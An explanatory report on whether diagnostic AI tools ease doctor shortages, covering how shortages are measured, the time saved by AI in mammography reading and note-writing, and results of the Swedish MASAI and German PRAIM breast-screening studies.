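# Can diagnostic AI ease doctor shortages? Evidence on workload, triage and clinician time

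## What a doctor shortage is and what diagnostic assistants do

A diagnostic assistant is a program that uses images, records or conversation to detect, rank or suggest diseases for a clinician or a patient. Health planners and software companies often propose such programs where doctors are scarce, reasoning that if software does part of a doctor's work, the same number of doctors can look after more people. How much this helps depends on what a country lacks and which part of a doctor's work the software affects.

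### Two meanings of "shortage"

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Health workforce*, projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. The WHO measures that shortage against what populations need. A shortage can also mean too few staff for the care that patients, insurers or governments will pay for.

In *Forecasting imbalances in the global health labor market and devising policy responses*, Scheffler, Campbell and colleagues (2018) distinguish needs-based from demand-based shortages of health workers. Need is the number of health workers a country requires to reach its health goals, demand is the number it can support through funded posts or paid services, and supply is the number it has. A needs-based shortage is need minus supply, and a demand-based shortage is demand minus supply.

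Their measure of need is a WHO benchmark of 4.45 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people. WHO's analysts derived it by scoring countries on 12 indicators, including immunisation, tuberculosis and clean water. A country earned credit for each indicator where coverage passed 80%, with more credit for those that address a larger burden of disease. The benchmark is the staffing level associated with the median score, which was only a quarter of the maximum, so it is a fairly low standard. The estimate of demand is based on national income, the number of people over 65 and households' out-of-pocket health spending.

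Measuring shortages by need and by demand can give very different results for the same countries. In 2013, low-income countries had about 690,000 health workers and needed 4.9 million, but governments and patients there could pay for only about 640,000. Measured by demand, those countries had a surplus of about 55,000 workers. For upper-middle-income countries in 2030, Scheffler and colleagues project a shortage of 1.7 million workers measured by need and 11.9 million measured by demand. These are rough figures based on incomplete national data, and they include nurses, midwives and other staff as well as doctors.

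A surplus against demand means there are more trained people than jobs. *Health labour market policies in support of universal health coverage*, a study of four African countries, finds that when governments train more staff to meet need but create no posts for them, graduates end up unemployed or emigrate. According to WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), the African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet 943,000 trained health workers had no job in 2024. WHO estimates that closing the gap would cost about US$4 more per person per year. Ghana News Agency's *Africa's Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026) reported that unemployment among qualified staff ranges from 7.2% in some countries to 56% in others.

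*Unemployed doctors protest in Pietermaritzburg* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a group of unemployed doctors protested in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal and demanded posts for about 200 colleagues. *We are willing to work but the posts are not there* (Segar, 2026) describes a doctor from a rural part of the province who qualified in 2022 and finished his internship and community service, but still had no public-sector job a year after he began applying.

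Bangladesh has the reverse problem. *Informing investment in health workforce in Bangladesh* measures public-sector demand by the number of posts the government has approved, and in 2021 a third of the 40,162 approved posts for doctors were vacant.

The size of the US doctor shortage depends heavily on how it is defined. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects a shortfall of 141,160 full-time doctors by 2038, as Advisory Board (2026) reported. According to HRSA's *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement*, its model assumes that people use care according to their health risks and finances. Care that people forgo because they can't afford it therefore doesn't count as demand, which makes the measured shortage smaller. *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimates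 a shortfall of about 37,100 doctors for 2021. That estimate rises to 117,100 if uninsured people and people outside the suburbs use care as insured suburban patients of the same age and health do, and to 202,800 if everyone uses care as insured white suburban patients do.

Workforce studies use terms inconsistently. Some use "need" and "demand" almost interchangeably, and some measure a shortage by the number of vacant posts, as *A synthesis of recent analyses of human resources for health requirements* found for high-income countries. Readers therefore have to check what a shortage figure measures.

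The difference matters for software because a tool that frees an hour of a doctor's day in effect adds an hour to the supply of doctors' time. In Bangladesh, extra hours from the doctors in post would partly cover the vacant posts. In KwaZulu-Natal, about 200 doctors are already available, but the province lacks posts for them. A tool could still add care there, but only if an hour it frees costs less than an hour from a newly hired doctor.

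### Four kinds of assistant

Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) sort medical AI by function in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials. Perceptive systems recognise patterns in images and signals, predictive systems estimate risks or recommend actions, and conversational systems converse with patients or staff. Diagnostic assistants can be sorted in a similar way into four kinds.

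Image readers look for disease in scans and photographs. One might mark a suspected bleed on a CT scan of the head. Risk scores use the patient's record. A hospital system might combine pulse, temperature and blood results to estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert the ward when the chance is high. The other two kinds, advisers for clinicians and chatbots that question patients, now usually rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read notes, converse and draft advice. An LLM adviser might review a draft note on a patient with chest pain and suggest a diagnosis that the note leaves out. A chatbot might ask a patient about a cough before the appointment and give the doctor a summary with possible causes.

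Risk scores and LLM advisers are forms of clinical decision support, which is software built into the clinician's workflow that gives advice or warnings about a particular patient.

### Five ways to save a doctor's time

Any of these tools could save time by one of five routes, and some tools fit more than one.

1. Removing a reader: many breast-screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently interpret the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a tool could take the place of one of them.
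2. Reordering a queue: the tool does triage, sorting patients or scans by urgency or risk, so that the likely emergencies come first.
3. Taking the history: a chatbot gathers symptoms and past illnesses before the visit, and the doctor starts from a summary.
4. Advising during the visit: the clinician gets a suggestion on the spot and may spend less time looking things up or referring the patient to somebody else.
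5. Deciding without a doctor: the tool issues a result that no clinician reviews before it takes effect. With scans, this is autonomous reading.

The routes affect a doctor's working day quite differently. Replacing a reader removes a countable task. Reordering a queue shortens the wait for patients with urgent findings but doesn't save the doctor time, since a doctor still has to read every scan. Advice adds something to read, so it saves time only if it shortens other work by more than the reading takes.

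*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles for a new medical test. A replacement test takes over from an existing one, a triage test comes before the existing test and decides who goes on to it, and an add-on test comes afterwards, usually for a subgroup of patients. Its example of triage is the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist for injured ankles that lets patients who test negative skip the X-ray. Triage in this sense removes work, but articles about AI also use the word for reordering a queue, which does not. *Targeted test evaluation*, a guide to designing accuracy studies, adds a fourth role, a test that opens a pathway where none existed, such as a new screening programme. A tool in that role creates work. For example, if an image reader brings eye screening to a district that never had it, the patients it finds will need an eye doctor.

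### Sensitivity, specificity and recall

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 1,000 women come for a screening mammogram and 10 of them have breast cancer. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% flags 9 of the 10 and misses one. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 891 of the 990 healthy women and flags the other 99.

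Recall means calling a screened person back for further tests after a suspicious result, though computer scientists use the same word for sensitivity. If the clinic recalls every woman the tool flags, 108 come back, a recall rate of 10.8%, and one in twelve of them has cancer.

If specificity falls to 80%, the tool still finds 9 cancers but also flags 198 healthy women, so 207 women come back for follow-up. That almost doubles the work, although sensitivity is unchanged. When nearly everyone tested is healthy, as in screening, specificity largely determines how much follow-up work a tool creates.

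### Why accuracy says nothing about time

Accuracy figures usually come from tests in which researchers run the program on stored scans or written cases with known diagnoses and count its correct and incorrect answers. These tests don't measure clinicians' time. The same tool, with 90% accuracy, saves a whole reading if it replaces a radiologist, but lengthens every reading if the radiologist first reads alone and then reviews the tool's marks.

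In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI tools that read medical images in real clinical use. In three of the 33 studies that timed a task, clinicians consulted the tool after their normal reading, which was bound to take longer. The task got shorter in 22 of the 33, and the difference was statistically significant in 13 of those. Wenderott and colleagues also pooled 12 of the studies in three separate analyses, none of which showed a significant effect. Only three of the 48 studies calculated what the time saved meant for workload. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, a later review, covers 38 imaging projects, of which 31 reported on efficiency but only 5 on workload or the number of work steps.

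Most published evidence does not test how diagnostic AI affects clinical care. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) graded the papers behind 173 radiology products on sale in Europe on a six-level scale. The two lower levels cover technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy, and the four higher levels cover effects on the radiologist's diagnosis, on treatment, on the patient's health and on costs for society. Of the papers, 57% studied stand-alone accuracy, and about 24% reached any of the four higher levels. Those levels include no direct measure of the clinician's time, which would count only through its effect on costs.

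Randomised trials do not necessarily measure whether AI reduces workload. Of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 40 favoured the AI system, but that count is based on each trial's main outcome, which was often a clinical one such as blood sugar or depression scores. These can improve without any change in workload. Software can also be useful without saving time. WHO reports that health workers in Africa correctly diagnose only about 62% of cases, and software that raised that figure would help patients even if visits were no shorter.

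### What each type of study can show about workload

A simulation is a calculation of what would happen if a clinic used a tool in a certain way. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, built a simple one with four inputs: how common the disease is, the triage test's sensitivity, its specificity, and how many of the existing tests a service can run. In the mammogram example, suppose the clinic has room for 108 follow-up examinations. If it examined women at random, without a tool, it would find about one cancer. With the tool at 90% specificity, it could screen 1,000 women and find 9 cancers with the same 108 examinations. At 80% specificity, it would run out of examinations after screening about 520 women and find fewer than five cancers. Bouttell and Hawkins applied their model to rapid Covid tests used before laboratory tests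 and found the same pattern. When capacity is short, a triage test increases the number of people tested and cases found, and a highly specific test increases both further.

Simulations are inexpensive, put no patients at risk and can compare many ways of using a tool, but they rely on assumptions about how people behave. A radiologist may read more slowly once the tool has removed the easy scans, or may recheck every scan it has cleared. A simulation captures these effects only if the modeller includes them.

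A before-and-after study measures a real department, for example by comparing reading times in the months before and after the tool arrived. Its results reflect what people actually do, but also everything else that changed in the meantime, such as new staff, a different mix of patients or a faster scanner. Many of the published studies are weak. Wenderott and colleagues rated 40 of the 45 non-randomised studies they reviewed as having a serious or critical risk of bias, and 17 of the studies that reported times did not describe how the times were measured.

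A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so that the other changes affect both groups alike. Bossuyt and colleagues recommend randomising when two tests interfere with each other, or when the question concerns what practitioners do. Workload studies meet both conditions, because they measure what doctors do, and a doctor who has seen the tool's answer cannot then read the scan as if she had not. For LLMs, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise by clinician or by institution, and compare doctors with and without the model, or the model alone with either. It also points out that deaths matter more than measures closely tied to the tool, but are harder to attribute to it because they have many other causes.

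The measured benefit of AI also depends on what a trial times. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review article on heart ultrasound, describes a Japanese trial with 585 examinations over 38 days. With AI assistance, an examination took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3, which on its own would make room for about a tenth more patients. But the number of examinations per day rose by 18%, from 14.1 to 16.7, so timing only the examinations would have missed much of the gain.

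Trials of LLMs are rare and tend to test old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 papers and found that 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published. This lag came mostly from the choice of model. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had picked one from a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, while trials of models still under development lagged no more than other kinds of study. Half did not specify the version, so the exact system they tested is unknown.

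## How much of a doctor's working time a tool can free

How much of a doctor's day a diagnostic assistant frees depends on how much time the doctor's task took before, how far the tool shortens it, and how much extra work the tool brings:

net time freed = task share × reduction in that task − new work created

Task share is the fraction of a clinician's total working time spent on the task the tool affects. The reduction is the proportion by which the tool shortens that task, so cutting a ten-minute task to six minutes is a 40% reduction. New work is the fraction of total working time spent on things the clinician does only because of the tool, such as checking its output or examining patients it flagged wrongly. If a doctor spends 10% of her time reading scans, a tool cuts that by 40%, and checking the tool takes 1% of her time, the tool frees 10% × 40% − 1%, or 3%, of her time.

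A tool that takes over a task can free only the time doctors spend on that task. If the task takes 5% of a doctor's time, the tool frees at most 5%. The work a tool adds can exceed that share, because a program that saves a minute on a scan can also send a healthy patient to an hour-long examination.

### Large cuts in small tasks

Radiologists' days show how much task shares differ. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two observational studies of how radiologists spend their time, then estimated how much various kinds of AI could shorten each task within five years. Three of his estimates, multiplied out for an eight-hour day and before subtracting any new work, give:

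| Task | Task share | Assumed reduction | Time freed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting scans, with AI drafting the report | 66.7% | 20% | 64 minutes |
| Choosing the settings for a scan | 5.5% | 60% | 16 minutes |
| Communicating with patients | 0.2% | 30% | 17 seconds |

Cutting the time radiologists spend on settings by 60% frees a quarter as much time as cutting the time they spend on scans by 20%, because they spend twelve times as long on scans.

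The shares come from two small studies, one of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and the other of a single trainee specialist. Many of the reductions are Langlotz's own judgement because nobody had measured them. He projects that all the tools together would cut the hours radiologists need for the same work by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of that comes from drafting reports and from programs that would clear half of all mammograms and 40% of X-rays without a radiologist. He expects much less from the kinds of tool that regulators have already approved. He assumes that reordering the queue shortens reading time by 1%, and that marking abnormalities shortens it by 5% for X-rays and not at all for other scans.

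### Breast screening in Norway

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated the share of radiologists' work spent reading mammograms in Norway. The national programme invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years and uses double reading. In 2024 it screened about 247,000 women at 16 breast centres, which had a combined 70.7 full-time radiologist positions.

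Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for each of the two readings per woman, or about 8,240 hours in the year. With a seven-hour day and 180 working days a year, that comes to 1,177 days, or 6.5 positions. This is about 9% of the radiologists' total workload of 70.7 positions. If AI replaces one of the two readers for every woman, reading falls by half, to 3.3 positions or about 4.5% of the workload.

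The share is small because reading a mammogram is quick and breast radiologists have a lot of other work. Consensus meetings, where they discuss any mammogram that either reader found suspicious, take up another 2.9 positions, and examining the women they recall takes up 6.2. All screening work takes 22% of their time. Much of the rest goes to women who come in with symptoms.

The share also varies between centres. One centre with two radiologist positions screened 15,935 women, and reading took 21% of its radiologists' time. Another with ten positions screened 20,598, and reading took 5%. The same software would free about 10% of the radiologists' time at the first centre and 2.5% at the second.

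Several assumptions may make the saving look larger than it is. The median reading time in the screening database was 25 seconds and the mean was 41, excluding readings longer than ten minutes. The researchers rounded up to a minute because radiologists do some of the work outside the recorded interval. With the measured mean, reading would take about 4.5 positions and AI would free 2.2 of them, roughly 3% of the workload. When the researchers ran their own check with 30-second readings and 226 working days a year, reading took only 2.6 positions. The calculation also leaves out the time radiologists, physicists and IT staff spend testing the software locally and monitoring its quality.

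Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. Some of the 70.7 positions may have been vacant, in which case reading took up a larger share of the working radiologists' time. Three-dimensional mammography takes longer to read, so a country that adopts it would have more reading time to save. But according to Hovda and colleagues, replacing one of the two readers for every woman is the largest cut that current European guidelines on double reading allow.

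The new work is mainly recalls. Hovda and colleagues allowed an hour of one radiologist's time for each recalled woman. Dropping a reading saves one minute and a recall takes sixty, so one extra recall for every 60 women screened cancels the saving. Norway recalled 3.2% of women in 2024, so the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.8%, or about 4.3% using the measured mean reading time. The table uses Hovda and colleagues' estimates of recall work, and its last column shows the 3.3 positions saved on reading, adjusted for the change in that work.

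| Recall rate | Positions needed for recalls | Net positions freed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 3.2% (as in 2024) | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 3.6% | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 4.5% | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| 5.5% | 10.8 | −1.3 |

At a recall rate of 5.5%, radiologists would have more work with the software than without it. A rise that large would be unusual, since prospective studies so far, including large ones in Sweden and Germany, have found unchanged or slightly higher recall rates. But even a modest rise to 3.6% would cut the saving by more than a quarter, while a fall to 2.0% would increase it by two-thirds. The software's specificity therefore matters about as much to radiologists' workload as replacing a reader does. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers, with limited time savings.

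### Reading times in working departments

The Norwegian figures were calculated by assuming that one reading disappears and the other takes as long as before. Measurements in working departments are less consistent. In the meta-analysis by Wenderott and colleagues, most studies that timed a task found a reduction in time, but the pooled analyses showed no significant effect.

Some studies timed the radiologist's reading, while others timed how long a scan or report waited. Wenderott and colleagues list reading times for 11 studies. Reading time fell in seven and rose in four, with changes ranging from 53% shorter to 29% longer. Only four of the seven reductions were statistically significant. In an American study of 2,501 CT scans, a triage tool cut the time to a finished report from about 60 minutes to 48. The radiologists' reading time fell by 12 seconds, from 26 and a half minutes, and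 that difference was not significant.

The most consistent savings came in radiotherapy planning, which isn't a diagnostic task. Clinicians outline organs on a scan so that the beam can avoid them. In three studies where software drew the first outline and the clinician corrected it, outlining took 30% to 51% less time, for example 28 minutes instead of 40.

The published studies may also overstate the tools' benefits. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on radiologists' workload, reports that 19 of the 48 studies in the meta-analysis declared a relevant conflict of interest and six more had a potential one.

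Newer reviews have not settled the question. In *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, 22 of the 31 projects that reported on efficiency found an improvement, seven found no change and two found a decline. Four of the five that looked at workload or work steps reported a reduction. In these counts, a saving of two seconds has the same weight as a saving of ten minutes.

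The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes only six studies that reported on efficiency. In one of them, which covered 18,680 chest X-rays, AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 seconds to 13.3, saving radiologists less than eight hours in total. Reading time fell from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 for X-rays the AI marked as normal and did not change for those with findings. A tool like this would therefore save more time in screening, where most scans are normal, than in a hospital ward.

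The same review describes a study with a larger effect, in which AI drafted chest X-ray reports. Reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 seconds to 19.8, which fits Langlotz's expectation that drafting will matter more than detection. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model.

### Paperwork as a comparison

Many doctors spend a larger share of their time writing notes than a Norwegian breast radiologist spends reading mammograms. *Five physician specialties that spend the most time in the EHR* (Robeznieks, 2024) describes a study of the computer logs of 200,081 American doctors. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, outpatient doctors spent 5.8 hours in the electronic health record, including 2.5 hours outside the schedule. That time also covers orders, messages and reading old notes. Writing notes takes about 2.3 hours, according to *Changes in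 Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). If working time is the eight scheduled hours plus the 2.5 outside them, writing notes takes up about 22% of it. A tool that halved the time spent on notes would free 11% of a doctor's time, more than twice as much as AI reading would free in Norway.

AI scribes record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note, which the doctor then reviews. The randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) compared two scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with doctors' usual way of working. It included 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties and ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025. Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group, while those using DAX showed no significant change.

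UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with the Nabla scribe, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. The control group also got faster, by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds of the drop came from the scribe. Over 20 visits, that saves less than eight minutes.

The task takes 22% of a doctor's working time and the scribe shortens it by 9.5%, which frees about 2% of working time, less than half of the 4.5% calculated for Norway. The comparison is uneven because the Norwegian calculation used an assumed reduction rather than a measured one. The trial may also understate how much time scribes can free, since doctors used them in only about 30% of visits.

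Observational studies find larger savings among frequent users. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes (10%) less on documentation per eight scheduled hours, and those who used a scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 minutes less. Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026) reports that 902 clinicians at a Boston-area health system spent 1.2 minutes less per visit writing notes overall, and that frequent users spent 2.5 minutes less. However, clinicians chose how often to use the tool, and those who kept using it were probably the ones it suited best.

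These studies also show why it matters to measure the whole day. In Rotenstein and colleagues' data, total time in the record fell by 13 minutes, slightly less than the 16 minutes saved on documentation. The difference may be chance, or some of the work may have moved to another part of the record. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* simulated primary care visits. Documentation took up 36.3% of visit time without a scribe and 11.2% with one. If the rest of the visit had stayed the same length, visits would have been more than a quarter shorter. They were somewhat shorter, but not significantly so, and clinicians spent additional time reviewing and editing the draft.

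In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 real consultations in Singapore, in which nine clinicians saw patients with and without a scribe. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes. Total time per patient fell from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient, up from 70% without the scribe.

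### Measured time and felt workload

A tool can make doctors' work feel lighter even if it saves them hardly any time. In the randomised trial of scribes, doctors rated their task load on a scale from 0 to 400. Compared with the control group, the score fell by 40 points with DAX, which had saved no measurable time, and by 32 points with Nabla, which had saved time. The Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. These were secondary outcomes, and the doctors knew whether they had a scribe.

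Clinicians' estimates of time saved can be unreliable too. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, tested a tool at NYU Langone Health in New York that summarises a patient's earlier notes before a visit. Over half of the 22 clinicians said it saved them time. In the logs, which were complete for 17 of them, average chart review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit, but the change was not statistically significant, and six clinicians took longer than before. The six who had been slowest before the tool saved an average of 49 seconds per visit, and the other 11 saved one second. The study had no control group, so some of that gap may be the slowest reviewers returning to their usual speed.

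*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports a logged saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or 68 minutes over a five-day week. In its survey, most clinicians reported saving hours per week outside the clinic. The survey included everyone, but the logs included only frequent users.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of perceived workload and burnout, with 2,885 participants. Most used some form of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding, rushed and frustrating a task was. Thirteen studies tested note-taking tools, and the tools consistently lowered these ratings. In three pooled studies, the odds of burnout roughly halved. However, the participants were mostly volunteers who adopted the tools early, and the burnout result is uncertain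 enough that a new hospital could see no benefit. Two pooled studies of documentation time showed no significant saving.

The review found only six studies of diagnostic tools, three on imaging AI and three on clinical decision support, and their results conflict. In a German radiology department, reading times for prostate MRI scans rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with a detection tool, but the radiologists' workload ratings did not change significantly. In an American children's emergency department, workload ratings rose from 43 to 57 after the hospital introduced an AI system that warns of sepsis. Decision support lowered workload ratings in two simulations, one of emergency transfusions and one of general paediatric care. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on both kinds of tool as very low.

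How heavy the work feels still affects a shortage, because exhausted doctors are more likely to leave. But AI scribes probably bring relief in ways besides saving time. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on Rotenstein and colleagues' study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to account fully for the drop in burnout that earlier studies found.

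## Replacing one of two readers in breast screening

A breast-screening programme that uses double reading can drop one of its two radiologists and still have a person look at every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates the evidence for AI in breast screening and colonoscopy above that for other uses because researchers have run randomised trials in both. The main breast-screening trial is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

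### The Swedish workflow

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer allocated each examination after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the radiographer nor the woman knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did.

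In the AI group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists switched on these marks only at the end of their own reading. Any radiologist could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

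Besides sorting the mammograms, the score was meant to guide how radiologists read them. The researchers wanted radiologists to look harder where cancer was likely and be slower to recall women where it was not. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they told radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but radiologists recalled only 38.9% of that group.

The program's settings should have put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. The program failed to score another 0.7%, and those also went to two radiologists.

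### How many readings it saves

In the Swedish workflow every woman gets one reading, and a share h of women get another, which makes 1 + h readings per woman instead of two. The proportion of readings saved is

(2 − (1 + h)) / 2 = (1 − h) / 2

The saving is 45% if h is 10% and 50% if h is zero. It can't exceed 50% as long as one radiologist reads every mammogram.

Hernström and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. By the formula, that reduction implies an h of 11.6%. But 7.9% of women had mammograms that needed two radiologists, and for that share the formula gives a saving of 46%.

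Consensus meetings explain the gap. There were 2,023 of them in the AI group and 1,958 in the control group, and the published totals come out to within about 30 readings if each meeting counts as two. The software doesn't reduce these meetings, so they dilute the saving. If c is the number of consensus meetings per woman, and is the same in both groups, the saving becomes

(1 − h) / (2 + 2c)

With h at 7.9% and c at 3.8%, that gives 44%.

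The MASAI researchers counted readings and meetings but did not measure the time they took. At one minute per reading, the time Hovda and colleagues allowed in Norway, the 48,444 readings saved would come to about 800 hours. The AI group also had 83 more recalls, which would offset about a tenth of that saving if each took an hour. The net saving could be smaller still, because a radiologist who knows that nobody will check her reading may take longer over it.

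### Cancers found and cancers missed

The Swedish radiologists found more cancers even with one fewer reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the trial's final results, which the table combines with the earlier counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
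| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

At screening, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a ratio of 1.29. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.09 to 1.51, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group had 83 more recalls, with 76 more cancers and only seven more false alarms.

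It is less clear whether finding the extra cancers helped the women. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. None of the extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, the kind least likely to progress.

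This is why the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. If one radiologist overlooks cancers that two would have caught, interval cancers should rise. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93.

### Is the 12% difference real?

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but this was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show only that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The new method saves work, so it doesn't have to be better. The margin was 20%, meaning the method would fail if the AI group's interval cancer rate could plausibly be 1.2 times the control group's or higher.

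The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the non-inferiority limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The result doesn't show that it was better, because the interval includes 1 (p = 0.41). As a rough check, two counts of about 90 will often differ by 13 or so through chance alone, and these differ by 11.

At the Swedish rates, a programme the size of Norway's, which screens about 247,000 women a year, would have about 430 interval cancers under double reading. With AI replacing one reader, the best estimate is around 50 fewer, and the confidence interval runs from about 150 fewer to about 80 more.

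Some coverage overstated the 12% reduction, which was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news item sourced from *The Lancet*, treats it as a finding. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls it a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant and still expects AI-supported reading to have a place in screening.

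Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). They present these comparisons as descriptive. All three differences are in the same direction, but one cancer can be in all three groups, and each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355 cancers) to 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420), a statistically significant difference. The rise needs careful interpretation because the researchers calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

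Over the whole period, the AI group had 65 more cancers than the control group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that so many more women in that group were ill at the start. Either radiologists found some cancers years earlier, or they found some that would never have caused trouble. If the extra cancers were found early, the next screening round should find fewer, but the trial covered only one round, as AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) points out.

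The results also come from one country, one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. Sweden's recall rate is low by international standards. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens ved mammografi* (2025), in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, notes that Norway differs from Sweden in the women it screens, how often it screens them and how many it recalls.

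### The German study

PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI, but its design was weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, employs some of the study's authors.

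The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as "normal" because it judged them clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they passed a mammogram it rated highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious location, and the radiologist had to reconsider. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings.

Each radiologist chose, one examination at a time, whether to use the AI viewer or the old software, so examinations were not randomly assigned. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. The researchers learned only during the study that some radiologists, who could see the "normal" tags in the worklist, read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to the old software for the rest. The control group therefore received more of the suspicious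 cases.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. For each examination, they estimated how likely radiologists were to use the AI viewer, given who was reading and whether the software had tagged the mammogram normal. They gave most weight to examinations where radiologists were about equally likely to use the viewer or not. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

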